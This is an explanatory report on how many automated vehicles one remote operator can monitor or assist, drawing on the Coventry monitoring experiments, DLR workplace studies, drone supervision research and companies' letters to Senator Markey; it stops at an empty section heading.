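# How many automated vehicles one remote operator can supervise, and what limits simultaneous requests for help

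## What remote operators do and three ways to count their capacity

An automated vehicle with no driver on board still depends on people, including remote operators, who usually work in a control centre and watch the vehicle, advise it or drive it over a mobile network. One operator normally serves many vehicles. The number matters financially because a taxi company that needs one operator per car saves no labour by removing the driver. It also matters for safety and traffic because a vehicle whose request for help goes unanswered may be stopped in a traffic lane. Published figures are hard to compare, mostly because they count different things.

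### Why a driverless vehicle still calls for help

Driving software learns from examples, but it keeps encountering scenes unlike any of them. Engineers call these edge cases. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021), in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, describe a novelty trailer in the shape of a dog, which software may classify as an animal even though it is moving at motorway speed. In a British trial, a vehicle stopped because its software mistook a cloud of exhaust smoke for a solid object. Context can be even harder to interpret than odd shapes. A human driver will creep forward through pedestrians blocking the road, but not if they have gathered around a casualty, and software may miss that difference.

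Other requests arise even though the vehicle has perceived everything correctly. For example, a lorry may block the street, leaving a minor traffic violation as the only way round. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) lists this among the typical jobs for remote help. Road works may also lie outside a vehicle's operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which its makers designed it. Better cameras would not prevent these requests, because a rule is stopping the vehicle.

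The mix of reasons for requesting help changes as the software improves. In February and March 2026, seven companies, including the truck developer Aurora (2026), described their remote operations in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Motional, which develops robotaxis, reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. These shares don't show whether the cars send fewer requests or just different ones. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, complains that none of the seven disclosed how often its vehicles request help.

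### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Remote monitoring means watching vehicles or their status without giving them instructions. Operators at Zoox, for instance, monitor its robotaxis but take no part in a trip until a vehicle sends a request. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a remote monitor as able to do little more than trigger an emergency stop.

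Remote assistance means giving a vehicle information, a confirmation or a path while it does the driving itself. For example, an operator might tell a car which lane a row of cones closes. SAE International, the engineering society whose J3016 standard supplies much of the industry's vocabulary, defines assistance as "event-driven provision, by a remotely located human, of information" that helps a trip continue. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* that, under this definition, the automated system performs the whole driving task throughout and the human does not have to respond in real time.

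Remote driving means steering, accelerating and braking from a distance in real time. Tesla uses it only as a last resort for its robotaxis. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph.

The vehicle remains responsible for avoiding collisions during monitoring and assistance. During remote driving, the human takes on that responsibility, although some designs let software override a dangerous command. Researchers disagree about how to classify some forms of instruction that are more than a confirmation but less than direct steering. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, its staff had used the tool only in training.

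The important difference for capacity is whether the operator can look away from a vehicle. A person who is steering one car cannot steer another. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on guiding vehicles through road works, studied assistance partly because a vehicle can follow the stretch of path it has been given while the operator turns to the next one.

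A remote operator's wrong answer can still be dangerous when the vehicle does the driving. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle can check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is much less able to check the answer to a question that its own software could not settle. So an operator who handles more requests by rushing the answers has not usefully increased their capacity.

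### One request from start to finish

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that approaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern and cannot determine which lane they close. The car sends that question to the control centre and keeps evaluating the scene while it waits. Waymo told the senator that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, so a count of requests overstates how much work the agents do.

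If the question remains unresolved, software assigns it to an available agent certified for that type of request. Tesla describes a similar arrangement, in which operators monitor a queue of help requests but connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. A request's waiting time is the time it spends with nobody working on it.

The agent then has to work out what is happening. Waymo's screen shows live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a three-dimensional model of what the car perceives, and the agent can rewind the video to see what led to the situation. The experimental interface that Colley and colleagues built for handling several requests at a time lists the requests on the left and shows the vehicle the operator is currently helping in the middle, with its speed and the reason for the request underneath. It can also show a second vehicle at the right edge, which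 the operator can observe but not guide.

The agent then responds to the request. In the cone example, the agent indicates the closed lane; in harder cases, the agent can specify a lane or propose a path. Motional's vehicles do more of the preparation. The vehicle stops and sends a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two successive lane changes to get around a jammed pick-up area. In both systems, the vehicle checks the instruction against its sensor data before it moves, and may delay or reject the instruction. Waymo describes a car that waited for a cyclist to pass before following a suggested route.

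Once the vehicle is under way, the operator releases it and returns to the pool. Handling time runs from when the operator opens the request to when they release the vehicle. Waymo says the average time between a request and its answer is "a matter of seconds". Little of that is network delay, which has a one-way median of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those in the Philippines. The operator spends most of the remaining time looking, deciding and clicking. Some requests take longer than average, and these are the ones that make other vehicles wait. Others can't be resolved remotely, so a roadside crew has to fetch the car.

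### What the vehicle does while it waits

A vehicle waiting for remote help may keep driving, pull over or stop where it is. Waymo's cars keep driving where they can. If nobody responds to a request from one of Aurora's trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars are typically stationary or moving very slowly by the time an agent sees the request.

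Stopping in the lane is the troublesome case. A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot continue, but the definition does not require the vehicle to be out of the way. Mutzenich and colleagues report disagreement within the industry over whether stopping in a line of traffic is an acceptable fallback. One risk Kalaiyarasan and colleagues list is that a vehicle obstructs others for a significant period while nobody attends to it. In the simulation by Colley and colleagues, other traffic may not overtake in the road works, so a vehicle that waits too long for instructions causes a jam behind it.

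The companies answer that their vehicles can reach a safe place on their own. Senator Markey's office objects that this assumes the vehicle can leave the road without guidance. That objection is fair where a street has no shoulder or where an obstruction prompted the request. The tolerable wait, meaning the longest wait acceptable for safety and traffic, therefore depends on the place as much as on the vehicle. A truck on a wide shoulder can wait far longer than a car stopped across a tram line, so the same operator can serve more vehicles if they typically stop in places like the shoulder.

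### Who does what in the control centre

Researchers usually divide the work among several roles. In a preliminary scheme by Schrank and Kettwich, which Colley and colleagues summarise, a remote coordinator tracks all incidents and how colleagues are handling them. Remote system operators manage a fleet and most closely match what companies call assistance agents. Remote driving operators control individual vehicles, and other staff support all three roles.

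Companies divide remote work differently. Waymo sorts its agents by the difficulty of the task, from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. A separate Event Response Team deals with collisions, police and towing. Zoox has described something close to the coordinator's job. It monitors how busy its operators are in real time, and if they are overloaded it can call in more staff, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders.

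### Three numbers that answer different questions

"How many vehicles can one operator supervise?" can mean any of the following:

- *Vehicles watched at once*: how many vehicles one person can monitor and still notice when something goes wrong.
- *Requests open at once*: how many vehicles can be waiting on the same operator at the same moment before answers come too late or get worse. The operator may still work on them one by one.
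- *Vehicles per operator*: the size of the fleet divided by the number of operators on duty.

The three counts can differ widely, as a hypothetical control centre shows. It has 200 robotaxis and five assistance operators on duty. One operator has been asked to watch the 12 cars on a newly opened route, and nobody watches the other 188. When a water main bursts, two cars stop in front of the flood and both requests for help go to that operator, who handles one while the other waits. The company could truthfully report 40 vehicles per operator, while the new route's manager would count the 12 being watched and the operator would count the two that need help.

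If two of the five operators go to dinner, the staffing figure rises from 40 to about 67, although the operators are no more capable than before. If all five are at their desks and the flood stops 20 cars instead of two, the staffing figure is still 40, even though each operator has four open requests.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Those agents do not continuously monitor any vehicles, and the 70 include the Event Response Team. The ratio therefore describes Waymo's staffing, not how many vehicles one agent could monitor or how many open requests one agent could handle.

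### How researchers measure whether an operator is coping

Researchers infer an operator's capacity by increasing the load and looking for signs of trouble, so the limit they find depends on which sign they use.

The simplest measure is the number of missed requests, those the operator fails to resolve in the time allowed. Colley and colleagues allowed 120 seconds, regardless of how many requests arrived together. Waiting time is more sensitive, because an operator may resolve every request and still leave vehicles standing. They counted the periods when a stopped vehicle needed an instruction and its request was not in the operator's main window, then averaged their length. This average can be low even when each vehicle stood still for a long time, because an operator who switches back and forth between two vehicles can split the waiting into several short periods.

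Participants fill in two questionnaires. The NASA-TLX gives the task load score, for which people rate the effort and strain of the task they have just done. Colley and colleagues used 20-point scales, where higher means harder. The System Usability Scale gives the usability score, based on ten statements about the system, such as how cumbersome it is or how easy it is to learn. This score runs from 0 to 100, where higher is better. It rates the tool, but it also matters for operator capacity because a clumsy tool takes up attention the operator could give to another vehicle.

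Situation awareness is the hardest to measure. Mutzenich and colleagues use Mica Endsley's standard definition, which separates perceiving what is in a scene, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. At the construction site, that would mean seeing the cones and a cyclist, understanding that the cones close the right-hand lane, and expecting the cyclist to move left. A driver builds up this knowledge along the way, but a remote operator who opens a request starts with none of it. Colley and colleagues used no dedicated scale for situation awareness and relied on logged data, including eye movements. Eye movements show where a person looked, which is only partial evidence of what the person understood.

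The terms "neglect time" and "neglected time" are easy to confuse. Researchers who study teams of robots use "neglect time" for how long a robot works acceptably with nobody attending to it, so a long neglect time frees the operator to help other robots. Colley and colleagues use "neglected time" for how long an open request goes unattended, so a long neglected time means a vehicle is stuck at the road works. Calling the first "unattended running time" and the second "waiting time" would make confusion less likely.

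## How many vehicles one person can watch

Researchers can measure how many vehicles a person can watch separately from how many that person can help, but most studies have mixed the two. The clearest attempt to separate them is *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), by Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell of Coventry University. They asked 24 people to watch between three and nine simulated vehicles and to pass to someone else any that seemed to be in trouble. The participants did best with five to seven vehicles.

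### The Coventry experiment

The participants were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring before. Each completed four 15-minute trials, one each with three, five, seven and nine vehicles, on a single 50-inch screen split into equal panels. Each panel showed a video of one vehicle driving through a simulation of the Coventry area. The handover to a second operator was pretend.

Participants in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) had to judge frequent vehicle stops, which lasted about 20 seconds on average and often had an ordinary cause, such as a red light. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a longer stop, averaging 51 seconds, that the researchers had designed to prompt the participant to call for help. In these "call dilemmas", the vehicle might request assistance, stay put after a light turned green, sit blocked at a junction or stop without giving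 a reason.

Participants could see the road ahead of each vehicle and a stopwatch showing how long it had been stationary. A short text gave the reason the vehicle had stopped and, when applicable, added "Possible Assistance Needed" or "Assistance Needed". The border of the panel was green while the vehicle moved. It turned amber after the vehicle had been stopped for ten seconds, and red if the vehicle could not determine whether it could move again.

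Participants' situation awareness was highest with five vehicles. They monitored best with five to seven and could manage temporary surges to nine without a significant loss of performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking ordinary stops for trouble and calling in the second operator needlessly.

Most people will have seen this result reported as five vehicles. The university's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (Coventry University, 2025), opened by saying that one person can safely monitor "up to five" vehicles, and the trade press, including Moran (2025), repeated it. The phrase leaves out the upper half of the best range. It also implies that three vehicles would be safer than five, but the people watching three made more needless calls. The researchers tested only odd numbers, so the true peak could as easily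 be four or six.

According to the release, performance "dropped considerably" at nine vehicles, but the paper's abstract reports no significant degradation. Both could be true if average performance fell but varied too much between people for the drop to be statistically significant. Bogg and Birrell recruited enough participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect, which left a 20 percent chance of missing an effect of that size. Because of this uncertainty, and because participants watched nine vehicles for only a quarter of an hour, the result is a poor basis for a staffing plan.

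Participants took 13 seconds to respond on average, which is quick enough to help a car that has stopped at a junction and can't proceed on its own, but far too slow to prevent a collision. A car at 30 mph covers about 175 metres in that time. No participant acted as a remote safety driver, so the five-to-seven range does not apply to that job.

### Too much to watch and too little

Overload is the easier failure to understand. A person can look closely at only one panel at a time, so each added vehicle spends longer unobserved, and switching between vehicles adds to the workload. Messages from the vehicles also take up attention. Coventry's participants valued clear and timely messages but found too many of them distracting. Mutzenich and colleagues likewise say that, in remote operation generally, the operator has to absorb every extra piece of information on the screen before deciding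 what to do.

Underload usually means that people miss things because too little is happening. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that radar operators detected fewer targets the longer they kept watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, notes that this decrement is more likely when a task demands little and the targets are rare. Both conditions would apply to an operator watching a few competent robotaxis on a quiet night.

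Psychologists disagree about the cause, and the answer affects how many vehicles to assign. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* divides the theories into two groups. In underload theories, monotony lets the mind drift. In overload theories, sustained attention is hard work that drains a limited supply of mental resources, which would explain why people find dull watching tasks tiring and stressful. Giving a bored operator two more vehicles might help if monotony is to blame, but it would make things worse if the operator's resources are running out, in which case a break would be the better remedy.

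The Coventry result at three vehicles doesn't fit either account neatly, because those participants acted too often. The university suggests that the task was too easy and left people over-alert. Bogg and Birrell offer a more specific explanation based on two psychological effects. The Zeigarnik effect is the tension that an unfinished task creates, which here keeps drawing participants' attention back to a car that hasn't moved. Action bias is a preference for doing something over waiting, even when waiting would work.

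Their data fit this explanation well. Participants were more likely to call for help the longer a vehicle stood still, with a correlation of 0.83. Passenger pick-ups and drop-offs accounted for 54 percent of unnecessary calls. Those stops were long, averaging 45 seconds, and participants couldn't see whether anyone was getting in or out. One participant said it became easier to believe the car had malfunctioned as time passed with no news. Several asked for a camera inside the cabin or for progress messages.

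This suggests why a smaller fleet might produce more false alarms. An operator with three panels has time to watch a stopwatch run until they feel compelled to call, while one with seven will probably have to look at another vehicle before then, and the first car may drive off in the meantime.

However, the experiment can't show whether the problem was too few vehicles or too few events, because call dilemmas came at a fixed rate per vehicle. A participant with three vehicles met one about every 3 minutes and 20 seconds, while a participant with nine met one about every 67 seconds. The best load might be one decision every minute and a half to two minutes, which took five to seven vehicles at Coventry but would take a different number in a fleet that got stuck more or less often.

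### An alert that made people wait

The same sessions included a second experiment, on the amber border. Bogg and Birrell expected participants to miss more vehicles in trouble without the colour change. To test this, they altered the last event for one vehicle in each trial so that its border never turned amber, even though the vehicle stood still for much longer than ten seconds. Half of these events were call dilemmas, and the other half were ordinary stops of similar length that participants should have left alone.

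Without the amber border alert, people called for help more often, both when they didn't need it and in the situations designed to need it. Bogg and Birrell think the border reassured people by giving the impression that the vehicle was aware of its situation. That reassurance is useful when a car is waiting for a passenger with luggage, but it leaves a stuck car waiting longer for help.

A weakness of the design is that the alert went missing only at the end of a trial, after participants had learned to expect it. Some may have thought that the display or the vehicle had failed, which would be a sensible reason to call someone. So the result shows how people respond when an expected signal doesn't appear, and people who had never seen an amber border might behave differently.

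The text messages had a stronger effect than the colours. Participants intervened 92 percent of the time when the vehicle requested it and left the vehicle alone 94 percent of the time when it did not, although many of the stops without a request were so ordinary that nobody would have considered intervening. This agreement matters for the five-to-seven range because a person can cover seven panels fairly comfortably if the job is mostly to read and endorse each vehicle's own assessment. The human adds most when a vehicle is stuck and its software hasn't detected the problem, and the range might shrink if such cases were common.

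Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle confirm when it is performing as expected and stay silent when it is uncertain, so that silence prompts the operator to look. A dropped network connection would also produce silence, so the operator would need some other way to tell an uncertain vehicle from an unreachable one.

Displays that use senses other than sight might raise the limit. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people at Cranfield University monitor one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a drone, while up to three others converged on it almost simultaneously. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to indicate where each hazard was, or both. They reported better situation awareness with the vest than with screens alone, and no increase in workload, whether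 the screens were on or off.

However, the participants rated their own awareness after each trial, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings track confidence more closely than accurate knowledge. A person watching seven cars would also need to know which car the vibration was about, and this experiment didn't test that.

### Two cars or seven

Jing Feng, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, gives a much lower figure than the Coventry team. *Simultaneous Remote Monitoring of Multiple Automated Vehicles* (Shoffner and Feng, 2024) describes an initial experiment that compared people watching one simulated vehicle with people watching two. Participants detected failures in the automation about as accurately with two, but their workload was higher. In NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026), Feng said the research showed that operators monitor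 two vehicles very well and do significantly worse with four.

Four is below the range in which Coventry's participants did best, probably because the two groups were looking for different things. A stopped car with a running stopwatch and a written explanation is easy to find on a crowded screen, and it will still be there in ten seconds. A failure in the automation may be visible only to someone who has been following what the vehicle was supposed to do. At two vehicles, effort rose without any loss of accuracy, which suggests that people still had some spare capacity and is consistent with Coventry's results. But the claim about four comes from a press release that gives no figures, so it is hard to weigh against an experiment that tested five, seven and nine.

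Feng points out that the location of the vehicles matters as well as their number. A single event, such as another car driving erratically, can endanger two vehicles at once if they are close together, but rarely if they are on opposite sides of a city. A control centre could therefore make supervision safer, without reducing the number of vehicles per operator, by assigning neighbouring vehicles to different operators.

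### Fifteen aircraft supervised, three controlled

Military researchers asked the same question about drones long before robotaxis carried passengers. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) describe a series of simulations with experienced drone operators in Israel. They report that one operator can supervise up to 15 aircraft but control no more than three, using both "supervise" and "control" in a narrow sense.

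Supervision meant checking a dozen or so readings from each aircraft for signs of a fault. Five operators began with five aircraft each and a paper checklist of acceptable values. The researchers then improved the display in stages and raised the number of aircraft.

| Display | Aircraft per operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper checklist, one aircraft on screen at a time | 5 | 5 minutes to check each aircraft; operators could not imagine adding a sixth |
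| All aircraft on screen, with marks for warnings and faults | 5, then 10 | 2 minutes to check each aircraft; most faults noticed within about 5 seconds |
| Readings grouped into four indicators per aircraft | 10, rising to 20 | Operators felt they were losing control at the 17th |
| One icon per aircraft on a map, with an alert for leaving the route | 10, rising to 20 | Operators coped with 15 to 17 |
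| Graphs added to show how each reading had changed | 10, rising to 20 | Operators traced the causes of faults much faster but coped with only 10 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Operators had needed an average of 13 minutes to find the source of a fault, and with the graphs they found it in under five minutes in 95 percent of cases. But the number of aircraft they could supervise fell by at least a third, because they could now diagnose faults and spent their time doing so, rather than just noticing that something was wrong.

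The same five people took part in every stage, with at least a month between stages, so practice may explain some of the gains. They were also specialists with four to seven years of experience, unlike the drivers at Coventry.

Operators directed each aircraft's mission and camera while automation did most of the flying. With two linked aircraft, one following the other, they kept a moving target in view and locked on for 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for a single aircraft. The second aircraft helped because both were doing the same job.

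In one study, ten operators each had to use three aircraft to guard a building, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Only three operators finished with any success, and the other seven gave up. In a later study with better software tools, single operators could manage three aircraft when all of them were watching the same building. With four, the operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth video feed.

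Porat and colleagues also tested ground vehicles, which moved along a border fence at 7 km/h while operators looked for obstacles and hazards. One person watching the cameras of five vehicles took 5 seconds to identify an obstacle and missed 4 percent of obstacles. In the baseline condition, a pair of operators shared one vehicle, with one steering and the other watching, and took 4 seconds and missed 3 percent. One person who both steered and watched a single vehicle took 7 seconds and missed 6 percent. So these operators did better watching five vehicles than driving and watching one. Only three people took part in the one-person conditions, but their results agree with Coventry's on watching about five ground vehicles.

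### Why published estimates run from two to twelve

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports that earlier estimates range from two to twelve vehicles, and attributes the spread to studies that combined monitoring with interaction. When the person watching also has to help, the estimate depends on how long and how complicated the help is.

In the Coventry trials, about nine call dilemmas arose every ten minutes when participants supervised nine vehicles. Handing one to a colleague takes seconds. If participants had needed to resolve each one themselves, at a minute each, they would have been busy for nine of the ten minutes and would barely have watched the vehicles. A researcher who tested that version could have correctly concluded that nobody can supervise nine vehicles.

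The number of vehicles one person can handle also depends on the level of automation. Porat and colleagues sort earlier drone studies by how the software involves the operator. In management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for approval, and one person could handle four or five vehicles. In management by exception, the software acts unless the operator vetoes the proposal in time, and one person could handle eight to twelve. Their own study reached 15 to 17 by removing every task except health checks.

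One operator can supervise well over twelve vehicles when supervising them as a group. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports research involving Oregon State University in which one person supervised more than 100 aerial and ground robots without an undue workload. The robots in a swarm can share a task, but each robotaxi has its own passengers and its own street, so the success of the other 99 does not help passengers in a taxi that is blocking a junction.

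The results of these studies therefore differ more because of the jobs than because of the people doing them. The number of vehicles a person watched is useful only with a description of what they were looking for, how the vehicles signalled trouble and who dealt with it.

### From the laboratory to a night shift

Coventry's participants worked for 15 minutes at a time. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline in vigilance happens in the first 15 minutes of a task, and performance levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes, so the trials were long enough to include much of the usual drop. But each trial had a different number of vehicles, which may have refreshed people's attention, and an hour of varied trials is a poor guide to performance in the sixth hour of a shift. Feng lists the safe length of a shift as an open question.

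Trouble was also far more common than it would be in a mature service. People miss more hazards, even obvious ones, when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed experiments in which drivers watched third-of-a-second clips of real roads and decided whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. The miss rate for the most dangerous quarter of the hazards was at least twice as high when hazards appeared in 4 percent of clips as when they appeared in half.

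A third of a second is much shorter than a 51-second stop, so the size of that effect won't carry over to a control room, though its direction probably will. A Coventry participant with five vehicles faced a call dilemma about every two minutes. If each vehicle in a real fleet had a comparable problem once every ten hours, someone watching five would see one every two hours. Mutzenich and colleagues raise the same concern about operators who handle very few requests per shift.

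Assigning more vehicles to an operator would help them stay alert on a quiet night, but it may also leave them with too many to check when something goes wrong across a district. Better software makes this trade-off harder because problems become rarer but could still affect several vehicles at once.

The Coventry range applies to operators who must watch vehicles, such as those following a new route or a driverless shuttle. It does not limit fleet size at the many services, including Waymo's, whose operators do not watch constantly.

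*What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (Bogg, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), a later review from Coventry, notes that some proposed commercial models have more than 30 vehicles per operator, and questions whether remote operation should scale this way. Watching that many vehicles would be more than three times the largest load tested at Coventry. The monitoring experiments can't support or refute the figure if operators only answer calls.

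A drawback of waiting for calls is that the vehicle must detect that it is in trouble. Feng and colleagues propose a "proactive" alternative in which operators receive more information and monitor vehicles more closely to anticipate problems. They expect faster responses and fewer bad decisions, but have not yet tested the idea with operators overseeing several vehicles.

Having someone watch every vehicle would be expensive for a large fleet. At five to seven vehicles per person, Waymo would need between 430 and 600 people on duty to watch its 3,000 vehicles, instead of about 70.

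## What it costs to switch attention between vehicles

An operator who only answers calls avoids the strain of watching many vehicles, but starts each request knowing almost nothing about it and needs time to understand the situation before giving any useful instruction. If the operator finishes each request before opening the next, that time is part of the handling time. An operator who switches between unfinished requests has to repeat some of the work each time they return to a vehicle.

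### What the operator has to work out

When a robotaxi stops behind a delivery van, the operator first has to establish where the car is, including the kind of road, the lane and the direction of the trip. The operator then has to find out why it stopped. The car may report a blocked lane, but the operator still has to see whether the van is parked or queuing for a traffic light. The operator also looks for anything moving nearby, such as oncoming cars or a cyclist coming up from behind. The operator can judge whether the car should wait, pass the van or reverse only after these checks, and the right choice depends on what everyone else will do in the next few seconds.

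In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) studied what people understand from such a scene. Ten British drivers watched eight videos filmed from a moving car. When each video stopped, they described what was happening and what could happen next. The road itself accounted for 30 percent of their remarks about the present, and pedestrians and other vulnerable road users for only 5 percent. Their own car's next actions accounted for 43 percent of their predictions, and those of other road users for 25 percent.

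These shares depend on what was in the videos, but the descriptions show that people don't work through the questions in order. When asked about the present, participants also made predictions based on small details. For example, they noticed a courier's logo on the van ahead and concluded it would probably stop to deliver a parcel.

Linkov and Vanžura (2021), in *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, point out that a remote driver cannot feel the car's speed or the slope of the road, as a person in the car can, and so has to check them on a display.

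Each time the operator returns to a vehicle, they have to check the traffic again because it changes quickly, even if they still remember the layout of the street. Someone who returns to the robotaxi after 30 seconds may remember that the van is parked and the street is narrow, but a cyclist who was 100 metres behind may now be alongside.

A vehicle still needs the operator's attention after the operator answers its request. In the sequence that experts describe in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator confirms a path, monitors the vehicle as it follows the path, and steps in if something goes wrong. The vehicle disconnects only after that. An operator who moves on right after confirming the path saves some time but skips the monitoring.

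### How fast people understand a scene on video

The best measurement of this first look comes from a doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022). Mutzenich showed 52 drivers 60 clips filmed with a 360-degree camera on the roof of a stationary car. Each clip showed a situation that might make an automated vehicle ask for help, such as a closed gate or a scooter lying in the road. Participants chose whether the car should go forward, left, right or back. They took 5.8 seconds on average and were right 92 percent of the time on a monitor, compared with 4.7 seconds and 96 percent with a headset that let them look around by turning their heads.

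These times are close to best-case. Mutzenich's team discarded 22 of its original 90 clips because the right answer was debatable. Participants had no menus to work through, and they knew the car would wait until it was safe to move, so they didn't need to find a gap in traffic. Even so, people using the monitor chose the wrong direction in about one of every 12 clips.

Mutzenich recommends the headset only for shorter periods because it may affect workload, although its advantage might suit an operator who changes vehicles often.

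How quickly an operator responds also depends on what they were doing before the request. In *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), researchers at Newcastle University tested remote drivers with a real 40-tonne automated truck that carried goods to a Nissan factory. The drivers either watched the truck continuously or read from a tablet until it needed them. Those who had been watching first responded after 2.9 seconds and reached a decision after 6.1 seconds, compared with 8.2 and 10.3 seconds for those who had been reading.

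Both times ran from the request, so the whole delay arose before the first response. Some of it was the time needed to put down the tablet. An operator switching from another vehicle wouldn't have to do that but would still have a different street in mind, and the experiment can't show how much that delays the response. The averages are also rough because few trained remote drivers were available.

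Operators can shorten the first look by deciding sooner, but in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026), participants caused more collisions the faster they decided. The study asked 37 people at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to tell a simulated vehicle when to turn left across busy traffic. In fog, with no visual aids, they averaged 0.41 collisions per turn.

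That rate is a poor guide to real roads, because participants faced no consequences for crashing and the simulated vehicle could turn into a collision, whereas Waymo and Motional let their vehicles reject dangerous instructions. But the trade-off is still a concern when vehicles queue for help, because an operator who can see three others waiting has a reason to hurry. The researchers advise against setting time limits for remote assistance.

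### The German workplace experiment

In an earlier DLR experiment, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, 2024) tested how people handle a request while also thinking about something else. The 34 participants had the engineering qualifications that German law requires of a "technical supervisor", its name for a remote assistant. They sat at a prototype workplace with seven screens and dealt with three routine requests. They confirmed that a vehicle could drive through a puddle whose reflections had confused it, set waypoints around a parked vehicle, and chose a new route past a closed road.

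In some trials, participants also heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous digit (the "1-back" task) or the one before that (the harder "2-back" task). This task represented other demands on an operator, such as a second vehicle's request. The table gives averages across the three requests.

| Second task | Seconds to accept a request | Seconds to resolve it | Self-rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | Task load score (1 to 21) |
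|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 43.5 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| 1-back | 6.2 | 40.6 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 2-back | 6.1 | 47.4 | 6.0 | 10.3 |

People felt less aware and reported a higher workload with the harder digit task (2-back), though the workload stayed below the middle of the scale. They took 6.8 seconds longer to resolve a request with the 2-back task than with the 1-back task. But the difference between the 2-back task and no second task was not statistically significant, and people were slightly faster with the 1-back task than with no second task.

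Practice probably explains this odd result, because everyone handled the three requests without digits first. The 2-back task therefore probably slowed them by more than the four seconds in the table.

The digits didn't slow participants' acceptance of new requests. A busy operator may still click "accept" promptly and then take longer to solve the problem, so judging a control centre by its response times could miss the delay.

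The experiment provides less evidence about serving several vehicles. Participants helped only one vehicle at a time and never had to return to one whose surroundings had changed. They listened to the digits but looked at the vehicle. Schrank and colleagues expect a second visual task to interfere more, so they describe the measured workload as a lower boundary. But the digits were more demanding than a second vehicle in one respect, because an operator can usually leave a new request in the queue for a few seconds. The researchers also timed the solutions but did not score their accuracy.

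The results suggest that people can resolve routine requests under a moderate mental load, but not that they can handle two vehicles at once. The researchers suggest letting operators concentrate on one request at a time and giving jobs such as talking to passengers to someone else.

### Leaving one vehicle for another

Psychologists use "switch cost" for the extra time a person needs when changing tasks instead of repeating one. With simple laboratory tasks, it is usually a fraction of a second. Switching between vehicles should add more time, because the operator has to take in a new scene as well as a new task.

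Suppose an operator has two open requests, each needing 6 seconds to understand the scene and 30 seconds of further work. Handling them in turn takes 72 seconds, with the first car released after 36. If the operator instead switches to the second car halfway through the further work on the first, they have to spend another 6 seconds understanding the first scene when they return. The second car is then released after 57 seconds instead of 72, but the first waits until 78. Interrupting a request therefore makes sense if the second car is in a much worse place, such as on a tram line, and can also make sense if the first car will need nothing for a while.

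The 6 seconds on returning is an assumption. A returning operator may remember enough to be faster, or may be slowed by outdated memories. None of the experiments described so far measured the effect of switching directly by comparing the same request with and without an interruption from another vehicle.

Research on other remotely controlled vehicles is inconclusive. Linkov and Vanžura cite one study suggesting that operating several at once might reduce situation awareness and another that found no significant drop. A more recent experiment, *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), gave each participant two unmanned ground vehicles and deliberately made both need help at the same time. But it was designed to compare ways of reviewing a training session, so it doesn't isolate the effect of switching between vehicles.

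The researchers in that experiment paused the simulation five times and asked participants about their awareness of each vehicle separately, which would help detect confusion between vehicles. An operator may remember that a road is blocked but forget which vehicle is facing it. In a fleet of identical robotaxis, the operator could then send a correct "turn left" instruction to the wrong car. The DLR and Royal Holloway experiments couldn't reveal this mistake, because participants had only one vehicle to instruct at any moment. The interface that Colley and colleagues built makes the mistake less likely by letting the operator guide only the vehicle in the main window.

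### Who watches the others

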